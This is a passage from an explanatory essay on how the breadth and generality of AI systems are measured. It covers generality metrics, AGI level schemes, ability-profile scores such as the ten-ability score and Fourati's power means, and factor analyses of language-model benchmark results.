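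An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5, which is the area under its curve (1 × 5). An agent that solves half of everything up to difficulty 10 has the same capability (0.5 × 10). For the first agent, *M* is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and the generality is infinite. For the second, *M* is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and the generality is 0.2. A third agent, which fails everything up to difficulty 5 and solves everything from 5 to 10, also has a capability of 5, but its spread is about 7.1 and its generality is 0.14.

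An agent with infinite generality is the most predictable kind, because if it can do a task, it can do every easier one. When an agent solves half of the tasks at each level of difficulty, its user has to find out which half, and the failures may all lie in one subject that it can't do at all.

On this metric, though, an agent that can do every trivial task and nothing else is perfectly general, even though its capability is close to zero. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues intended this, and they described the large language models of 2021 as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks. But their "generality" differs from breadth in the usual sense, and an assessment of breadth needs measures of both generality and capability.

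For their experiments they rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1. An agent scores 1 if it solves everything up to some level, 0 if its success rate is the same at every level, and −1 if it solves only the hardest tasks. They then applied the metric to people, animals and machines:

| Test | Subjects | Mean generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
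| Letter sequences | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted images | People, macaques, six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises (difficulty from similar flowers) | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises (difficulty from a decision tree) | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The letter sequences show most clearly why it helps to measure capability and generality separately. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet reached high capabilities, between 11 and 12. Yet they were less general than most of the people tested, because they solved some hard sequences of that kind but failed easy ones built on a different pattern. On another benchmark, though, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

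Psychologists have long debated whether general ability matters less among more able people. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found little sign that generality falls as capability rises. The strongest correlation between the two, 0.92 for image recognition, may be partly due to the experiment's narrow range of difficulties. The only clearly negative correlation came from a test in which programs identified the species of an iris from four measurements. It was −0.32 when the researchers rated a flower as difficult if most similar flowers belonged to other species. For the same programs and flowers, it was 0.11 when they rated difficulty by the number of yes-or-no conditions needed to identify the flower.

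The metric avoids weighting different subjects, but it depends heavily on how the examiner measures difficulty. A low score can mean that an agent is specialised, or that the examiner has misjudged which tasks are hard. The rat experiment, for example, treated odour tests as harder when there were more odours to remember, but the rats' success rate was nearly the same however many there were.

### Counting human intervention

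Boris Kriuk's *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) proposes calling a system narrow if a person has to adapt it whenever its circumstances change, regardless of how many tasks it can do. An image classifier is narrow by this definition because engineers have to retrain it for a new kind of image. Kriuk considers most large language models narrow too, because users and engineers have to keep rewriting prompts or training the models further.

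His "adaptivity index" puts a number on this:

$$\alpha = \left(1 - \frac{h}{h_{\max}}\right) \rho$$

Here *h* is the average number of settings a person has to choose for each new task, and *h*ₘₐₓ is the number for a specialised system tuned by hand. The last term, ρ, is the system's performance as a fraction of that specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, and an adaptable system needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

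The index draws attention to the work people do to prepare a system for each job, which benchmark scores leave out. Goertzel's description of narrow AI already contained much the same idea, and Kriuk makes it a matter of degree. But the count is arbitrary, since a long prompt could be one setting or fifty, and Kriuk reports no experiments that show how to decide. The definition also does not distinguish between adapting to a task and being told what the task is. For example, a human translator has to ask which language the client wants, but that does not make her narrow.

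A high index also does not imply breadth. Kriuk gives the example of a program that configures itself to solve a certain class of equations and can do nothing else. This program could score close to 1 on those equations because the index, like the other measures, applies to whatever tasks the examiner has chosen.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some researchers go further and argue that nothing can be general, whatever the measure. They often appeal to a result that David Wolpert and William Macready published in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). It concerns algorithms that search for the best value of an unknown function *f* by trying one input after another. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any number of trials *m*,

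$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where $d_m$ is the list of values that the algorithm has found so far. The sums run over every possible function, and they are equal. So if one algorithm beats another on some functions, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

A related result holds for learning from examples. Suppose a program has been trained on some labelled photographs and has to label two more as "cat" or "not cat". There are four possible pairs of correct labels. If the program answers "cat" for both, it gets two right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in the other, an average of one. Every other pair of answers has the same average, so if the four cases are equally likely, the program's training can't improve its expected score.

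The theorem is correct, but it averages over all functions equally, and almost all functions have no pattern. If thirty yes-or-no facts describe each item in a collection, there are about a billion possible items, and about 2 to the power of a billion ways to sort them into two groups. Programs of up to a million bits could describe only a vanishingly small fraction of those groupings, and the rest are long lists of arbitrary labels.

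Legg and Hutter defended universal intelligence by arguing that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to it, because its weights are not uniform. Chollet likewise distinguished tasks that could arise in our universe from the theorem's "any task at all", though he didn't think even the smaller set was a reasonable goal for AI.

Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi and colleagues supported the same reply with experiments in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). They argued that real data are much simpler, in Kolmogorov's sense, than uniformly random data, and that neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. Networks designed for images could compress data from seemingly unrelated subjects, which required their assumptions to suit those data too. Even untrained language models with random parameters tended to generate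 simple sequences. A single learner can therefore do well across many real problems without contradicting the theorem, though whether it can match a specialist on each of them remains open.

### Whether people are general

In February 2026, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and three co-authors made a broader case against generality. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. It says people think of themselves as general because they can't easily perceive what they are unable to do. Evolution made them good at tasks that mattered for survival, such as walking and recognising objects, and some of these have proved harder to program than chess.

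The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Chess programs that are not especially hard to write can easily beat him. The paper concludes that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that even the most dedicated human specialist can't adapt very far outside the range that evolution prepared people for. It adds that many animals have skills people can't match, such as echolocation.

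Carlsen's defeats are good evidence that people are worse than machines at chess, but not that people lack breadth. A person who can learn chess, plumbing and medicine to a useful standard is broad even if a machine could do each of them better. The defeats would show a lack of generality only if generality required performance close to the best physically possible, and almost no one uses the word that way.

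Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to an earlier version of LeCun's argument in a post on X in December 2025, and Elon Musk endorsed the reply. Goldfeder and colleagues report that Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis thinks the human brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so with enough time, memory and data the brain could learn anything computable.

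LeCun and his co-authors answer that even if the brain could in principle compute anything, a real person has limited time and memory, and so handles only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is a strong reply to the Turing machine comparison, since a cheap laptop is also general-purpose in that sense, and nobody takes this as evidence of intelligence.

But the share of all possible functions that a person can handle is a poor measure of breadth, for the same reason that the uniform average is. Being unable to memorise a billion random labels wouldn't ordinarily count as lacking a skill. The two sides use different sets of tasks. People are extremely specialised if every computable function counts equally, and very broad if only problems that arise in human life count. Neither result is surprising, because human life consists largely of problems that people have found, invented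 or chosen, and people tend to avoid problems they can't handle. Measuring how general people are on a neutral basis would require a set of useful tasks that nobody had selected with people in mind, and the trouble over reference machines suggests that it would be hard to agree on one.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is the scope of the tasks, which can be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Universal intelligence requires an agent to do anything computable. OpenAI's definition requires a system to do most economically valuable human work, while Chollet's requires it to learn tasks within the range of what humans can do.

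They then reject all of these definitions, for three reasons. Definitions that cover anything computable are not feasible, because a system with finite energy would have almost none for each of infinitely many tasks. Definitions based on human tasks contradict themselves, because they treat a limited range as "general". Definitions based on doing tasks are impossible to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

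The energy argument has the same weakness as the appeal to no free lunch, since it assumes that every task deserves an equal share. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent could concentrate on the simplest environments and lose very little of its score. Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score, although their proof relies on a stored table of AIXI's early moves that nobody could build in practice. The charge of contradiction is mainly an objection to the word "general", and a definition that states its scope can be useful even if that word doesn't fit it.

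Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and also to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. Speed of learning is easier to measure than the ability to do everything, and it fits the aim of building systems for work that nobody has planned yet. But an examiner still has to choose which skills to time and how to weight them. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks to those with "utility", which they acknowledge they have not defined.

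Proponents of SAI also predict that specialists will outperform generalists, because training a system on several tasks at once can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for the same parameters. Their best example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that made dramatic gains in predicting the shapes of proteins by working on that alone. They think it very unlikely that one AI could both predict protein shapes and fold laundry as well as a specialist in either task. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common. GPT-6 Astra also writes software and fills in spreadsheets, so its near-perfect score on FrontierMath suggests that this help can be considerable. Only a comparison with a mathematics specialist built with similar resources could show whether the other training made it worse at mathematics.

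LeCun's side of the argument sees robotics as the hardest case for general language models. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that intelligence requires more than language, and cite the test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. They also argue that small errors build up as a model predicts its output piece by piece, which makes long interactions with the world unreliable. They favour systems that learn a compact internal model of how the world behaves and use it to plan.

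In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the AI testing company Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. A general language model can therefore control a simulated body, though not yet reliably. A simulation can't show how well the model would handle real objects in an unfamiliar home.

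## Scoring breadth against human abilities

Comparing AI systems with people is a practical way to choose test tasks. An examiner can list the abilities people have, test a system on each and compare its results with theirs. The examiner still has to decide which people to compare the system with, and how to turn the results into a judgement about breadth.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) combines performance and generality in a grid. A Google DeepMind team that included Shane Legg released the scheme, one of the best known, in 2023 and revised it in 2025. The examples below are the team's placements from 2023, which it called approximate.

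| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculators | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a 1971 program that followed instructions about toy blocks | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
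| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional ("Virtuoso" until the revision) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

The percentiles are relative to adults who have the relevant skill. English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the general column more demanding than it looks. Hardly anyone can translate Finnish, read X-rays and audit accounts, so a system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults in all three would have an unusual range of skills.

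A general system's level is the standard it meets on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore classed the chatbots as Emerging AGI.

They did not specify what percentage of tasks counts as "most", but they expected the threshold to be very high, though probably not 100%. A system competent at 60 out of 100 tasks can do most of them but would fail a 90% threshold. They also left open which tasks to include and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be required.

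The grid has six levels of performance but only two of breadth. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks. An office assistant that handled only letters, scheduling and bookkeeping would not fit well in either column. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range, so they could have expressed it as a count or a percentage, but only with an agreed list of tasks.

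Some of the placements are odd. A calculator beats everyone at multiplication but is in the bottom row because it isn't AI, even though Morris and colleagues want to judge systems by their capabilities, not their inner processes. Watson is rated only Competent although it beat two *Jeopardy!* champions, which makes sense only if its task was broader than the quiz. MYCIN isn't in the grid, but its ratings against Stanford specialists suggest it was at least Competent at prescribing for meningitis.

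The levels help explain why people disagree about AGI. Morris and colleagues match three views of AGI to different levels: Emerging for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that it had already arrived, Competent for Legg's definition and Exceptional for OpenAI's. Two people who agree about everything a model can do could therefore still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Developers rarely publish the data needed to place a 2026 model in the grid. The headline results for GPT-6 Astra are mostly percentages of tasks completed, which don't show how many skilled adults would have done better.

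### The ten-ability score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives each system a single percentage score. To count as AGI, a system must at least match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of one well-educated adult, not the combined skills of all such adults. The score leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of statistical studies of how people's scores on different tests vary together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and each of those into narrower ones. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

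| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around a limited set of flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
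| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

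The ten points for each ability are split among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or want) are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the point for adaptation, which tests whether it can discover an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses.

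GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 in total. Ten of those points came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not handle images or sound. Another 13 came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A harness can save notes to a file and feed them back later, so a system built around the model might be able to answer a question about a story from the day before, even though the model alone scored zero.

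Equal weights are simple, but they make speed count as much as mathematics. Doubling the weights of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 66%. Doubling the weights of the three memory abilities would instead lower it to 50%.

A score of 100% probably also overstates what a typical educated adult can do. The sample questions include one on the role of Iran's Guardian Council and another that requires integral calculus, and many well-educated people could answer neither. A person could therefore score below the "AGI" level on this test without lacking general intelligence in any ordinary sense.

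Nobody appears to have published a ten-ability score for a 2026 model. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for a model from 2025, and much has changed since then. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 in a harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability.

Other tests based on human psychology also show jagged profiles. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports how models scored on adapted parts of the WAIS-IV, a widely used adult IQ test. They scored at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension and working memory, but consistently below the 1st for perceptual reasoning, which involves visual puzzles.

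The high working-memory result is compatible with GPT-5's 4 out of 10 because the tests differ. The WAIS-IV tests working memory mostly with digits and mental arithmetic. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory in text, and lost its six points on sounds, images and combinations of the two. Comparing two profiles therefore requires checking which tasks each label covers.

Human tests are also uninformative at the extremes. A model at the top of the scale can't show further improvement, and one at the bottom may improve considerably before its percentile changes. The WAIS-IV team therefore built a new benchmark with tasks far beyond human limits.

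### How to combine uneven scores

Scores of 90 and 10 have the same average as two scores of 50, so an average can hide a serious weakness. Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that averaging relies on the false assumption that strengths can make up for weaknesses. For example, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so one missing ability may limit many others.

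The power mean allows an examiner to choose how heavily low scores count:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability *i*, *n* is the number of abilities and *p* sets how heavily low scores count. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean. For scores of 90 and 10, these three means are 50, 30 and 18. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score, 10.

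Fourati avoids choosing a single value of *p* by averaging the results for all values from −1 to 1, which amounts to measuring the area under a curve:

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

The ten-ability profiles then give these percentages:

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

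GPT-5's average is 58% here because Fourati used an earlier version of the scores. In that version, Hendrycks and colleagues listed GPT-5's working memory score as 5 points in their summary table, although their detailed scores added up to 4.

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 should strictly be zero, because its score for memory storage is zero and anything multiplied by zero is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a small floor, ε. The calculation for GPT-5 is

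$$\sqrt[10]{90 \times 100 \times 100 \times 70 \times 50 \times 40 \times 40 \times 60 \times 30 \times \varepsilon}$$

The score is 0 with no floor, 16 with Fourati's floor of one millionth of full marks (ε = 0.0001), and about 39 with a floor of one hundredth of full marks (ε = 1). The corrected profile, with 40 for working memory, scores 0, 15 and 39 with the same floors.

Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. But a test with a hundred questions can't distinguish a competence of one in a million from one in a thousand, so a floor of one in a hundred is at least as easy to defend. The area score is less sensitive to the floor than the geometric mean, but it would still rise from about 22% with no floor to 36% with a floor of one in a hundred.

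A zero also makes the strict measures very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

Fourati supports the area score by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on that test, closer to the model's area score of 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's area score of 7% is likewise close to its 6% on another hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because benchmark scores depend on how hard the questions are.

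Fourati also applies geometric means inside each ability and finds that GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% and its auditory score from 60% to about 1%. Some of the zeros that cause these falls are in parts worth a single point, such as musical judgement, so the results may reflect coarse scoring as much as gaps in the model's abilities.

Penalising gaps is most justified when a task needs every ability at once, and less so for general intelligence as a whole. A blind person with full marks for the other nine abilities would average 90%, but their geometric mean would be only 25% with Fourati's floor and zero without one. Few people would accept 25% or zero as a measure of that person's general intelligence. People work around missing abilities, and an AI system with the right tools may do the same.

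*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes an even stricter rule. A system's score for each family of tasks is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and the system reaches a level only if its score in every family passes that level's threshold. GPT-5 would fail any level that required some long-term storage, however good it was at mathematics. Chojecki does not say how high the thresholds should be and has not scored any systems with the rule.

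For a particular job, it makes more sense to look at the abilities the job needs. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes a test in which each question requires some of eight groups of abilities. The method uses a soft minimum, which gives the lowest values the most weight but still counts the others. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates, but the systems' profiles had broadly similar shapes. The strongest abilities included language, social cognition and memory for facts. The weakest included planning actions, instrumental reasoning and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight.

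### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a new way to compare AI systems with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) argued that earlier efforts, including the ten-ability score, did not cover all of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance.

Their framework also has ten abilities, but the list is different. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as judging how likely an answer is to be right. Executive functions include planning and holding back a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic abilities.

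Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of their total score, while Burnell and colleagues treat it separately because it partly depends on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues also put working memory under executive functions rather than memory. Both lists draw on decades of research, but they differ on what the main abilities are.

The framework has three steps. First, examiners give the system a broad set of tasks for each ability. The tasks should be private so developers can't train on them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Third, the examiners calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each ability.

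The human comparison group should be a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. The Levels of AGI grid uses a different group. On a programming task, it compares the system only with programmers, while the median person in a representative sample might not be able to program at all. A beginner's program could therefore be above the 50th percentile of the representative sample but far below the 50th percentile of programmers.

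Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten results into a total. They say that a system below the median on any ability is likely to struggle with at least some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

Most people would not score above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would, since the chance is one half to the tenth power. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be higher. A system that scored just below the median on one ability might have a more even profile than most people in the sample.

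*AwarenessBench* (2026), a separate test of several cognitive functions, gives some idea of how much more uneven language models' abilities are than people's. The range of scores across functions averaged 9.44 points for groups of people with at least a secondary education and 45.27 points for the models. Part of the difference may be due to averaging scores within each group, which smooths out its members' individual strengths and weaknesses. The leading models were about as good as people on many functions, but worse on metacognition and self-awareness.

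Burnell and colleagues illustrated their framework with three imaginary systems because many of the tests did not exist yet. The gaps were largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those five abilities.

The framework applies to whole systems, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may be hard to separate. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that a better harness then makes a system count as more intelligent, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical dates online, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. Giving the human participants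 the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

### GPT-6 Astra and the proposed tests

A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society compared the model's published results with a long list of proposed tests for general intelligence. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages. The list also includes Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, the Levels of AGI, and tests of game playing, driving and scientific discovery.

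The evidence covered only some of the proposed aspects of general intelligence. The AGI Society relied on results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which asks whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Other aspects had no direct test on Astra.

One of the few direct comparisons with people came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with no written instructions. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the puzzles, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, although its score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. This is strong evidence that Astra can work out the rules of new puzzles efficiently, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

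The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with what other models had done. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had formalised and checked it. A score for Astra's breadth should count only the formalising and checking, though the whole project is evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together.

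Some proposed tests have a clear pass mark. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. But other researchers have not adopted that list as the standard, and the AGI Society concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Toby Walsh argued in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

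## Whether breadth is one quantity or several

Every scoring scheme described so far uses weights that somebody chose. Another approach is to look at how scores on different tests vary together across many systems. If the systems that do best at mathematics also do best at law, coding and translation, one number describes most of the difference between them. If the rankings differ from subject to subject, it takes several numbers.

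Since 1904, psychologists have asked whether people's mental ability is one quantity or several. That year, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single underlying quantity, *g*, or general intelligence. Researchers now apply the same statistical methods to AI models, treating each model like a person taking a set of tests.

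### How factor analysis works

Suppose five language models take three tests:

| Model | Algebra | Law | Map reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 60 |

Models that are good at algebra tend to be good at law. The correlation between the two is 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Map reading has a correlation of 0 with both.

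Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models. Researchers usually rescale the tests first so that each contributes one unit of variation. For two tests with a positive correlation *r*, the best sum weights them equally and captures (1 + *r*)/2 of the total variation. For algebra and law, this first component captures 90% of the variation. D and E tie for the highest score on it, and A and B tie for the lowest. The second component, the difference between the two scores, captures the other 10% and separates D from E and A from B.

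Adding map reading brings the total to three units of variation. The component for algebra and law still accounts for 1.8 units, which is now only 60% of the total. Map reading forms its own component, which accounts for 33%. Summarising the table well now takes two numbers instead of one, even though the models have not changed.

Factor analysis is similar, but it assumes that each score depends partly on a hidden quantity, called a factor, that affects several tests:

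$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model *i*'s rescaled score on test *j*, and $g_i$ is its level on the factor. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test *j* depends on the factor, and $e_{ij}$ covers everything else, including luck. A factor with equal loadings on algebra and law would account for 80% of their variation, less than the component's 90%, because factor analysis leaves out whatever the two tests don't share. Percentages from the two methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

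### Studies of language models

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. They interpreted these as comprehension (explaining 33% of the variation in scores), predicting the next word (31%) and reasoning (17%). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting words, a trade-off that a single score would hide. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample, though a second statistical method grouped the tasks in much the same way.

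*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a strong general factor in a much larger sample of 591 models compared on 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, while the human one typically accounts for 40 to 50%. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. The correlations were higher than in people partly because the models' tests were longer, and luck matters less over hundreds of questions. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than the human figure.

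In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analyzed the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. From these components, they predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using only data from weaker models. Programming ability was especially important for that prediction, so more than a model's overall level mattered.

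The research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* separates the underlying data, which by 2025 included tests of operating computers and of very hard mathematics, into components. The first component captured about half of the variation. The second was barely larger than random data would produce, but it was easy to interpret. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks but weaker at video and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and GPT-5 was at the bottom. For someone choosing a model to operate a computer, differences on the second component could matter more than a few points on the index.

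In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on other coding benchmarks.

Two studies from 2026 also found a dominant general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used only 19 models and five benchmarks. The results line up by the number of tests:

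| Study | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 | 90% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 66% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 27 | 33% |
| Epoch AI | Up to 39 | About 50% |

The share mostly falls as the number of tests rises. A little of this is arithmetic. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is

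$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If the tests had a correlation of 0.7 with each other, going from 5 tests to 12 would lower the share only from 76% to 73%. The studies also differ in their models and methods, but much of the fall across them is probably because longer lists include more varied tests. A single number for breadth therefore looks more adequate when researchers test fewer kinds of ability.

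### Why the scores rise together

Progress over time is one cause. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations even between tests that rank current models differently. Krakauer estimated this effect by subtracting the score predicted from each model's release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the pattern remained.

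He also argued that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for four models released from September 2024 onwards. By then some developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through many steps before answering. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline, and the share stayed above 90% when he pooled models from all periods.

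The correlations that remained between the five tests after he removed the first component are weaker evidence of hidden specialisation than he took them to be. They were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24, but arithmetic alone would produce an average of about −0.25, because when five tests have almost equal weights, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. The positive correlations that remained between difficult mathematics and science (0.59) and between simpler arithmetic and coding (0.53) are more informative.

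Model size is another possible cause of the correlation between tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that adjusting for the number of parameters lowered the average correlation across 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and argued that the general factor is largely a proxy for size. As further evidence, Kearns showed that a factor with 72% of the shared variation split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14%, when the analysis included size and stretched out differences near the top and bottom of the percentage scale. However, stretching the scale without including size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the number of factors in this case seems to have depended more on how Kearns scaled the scores than on model size.

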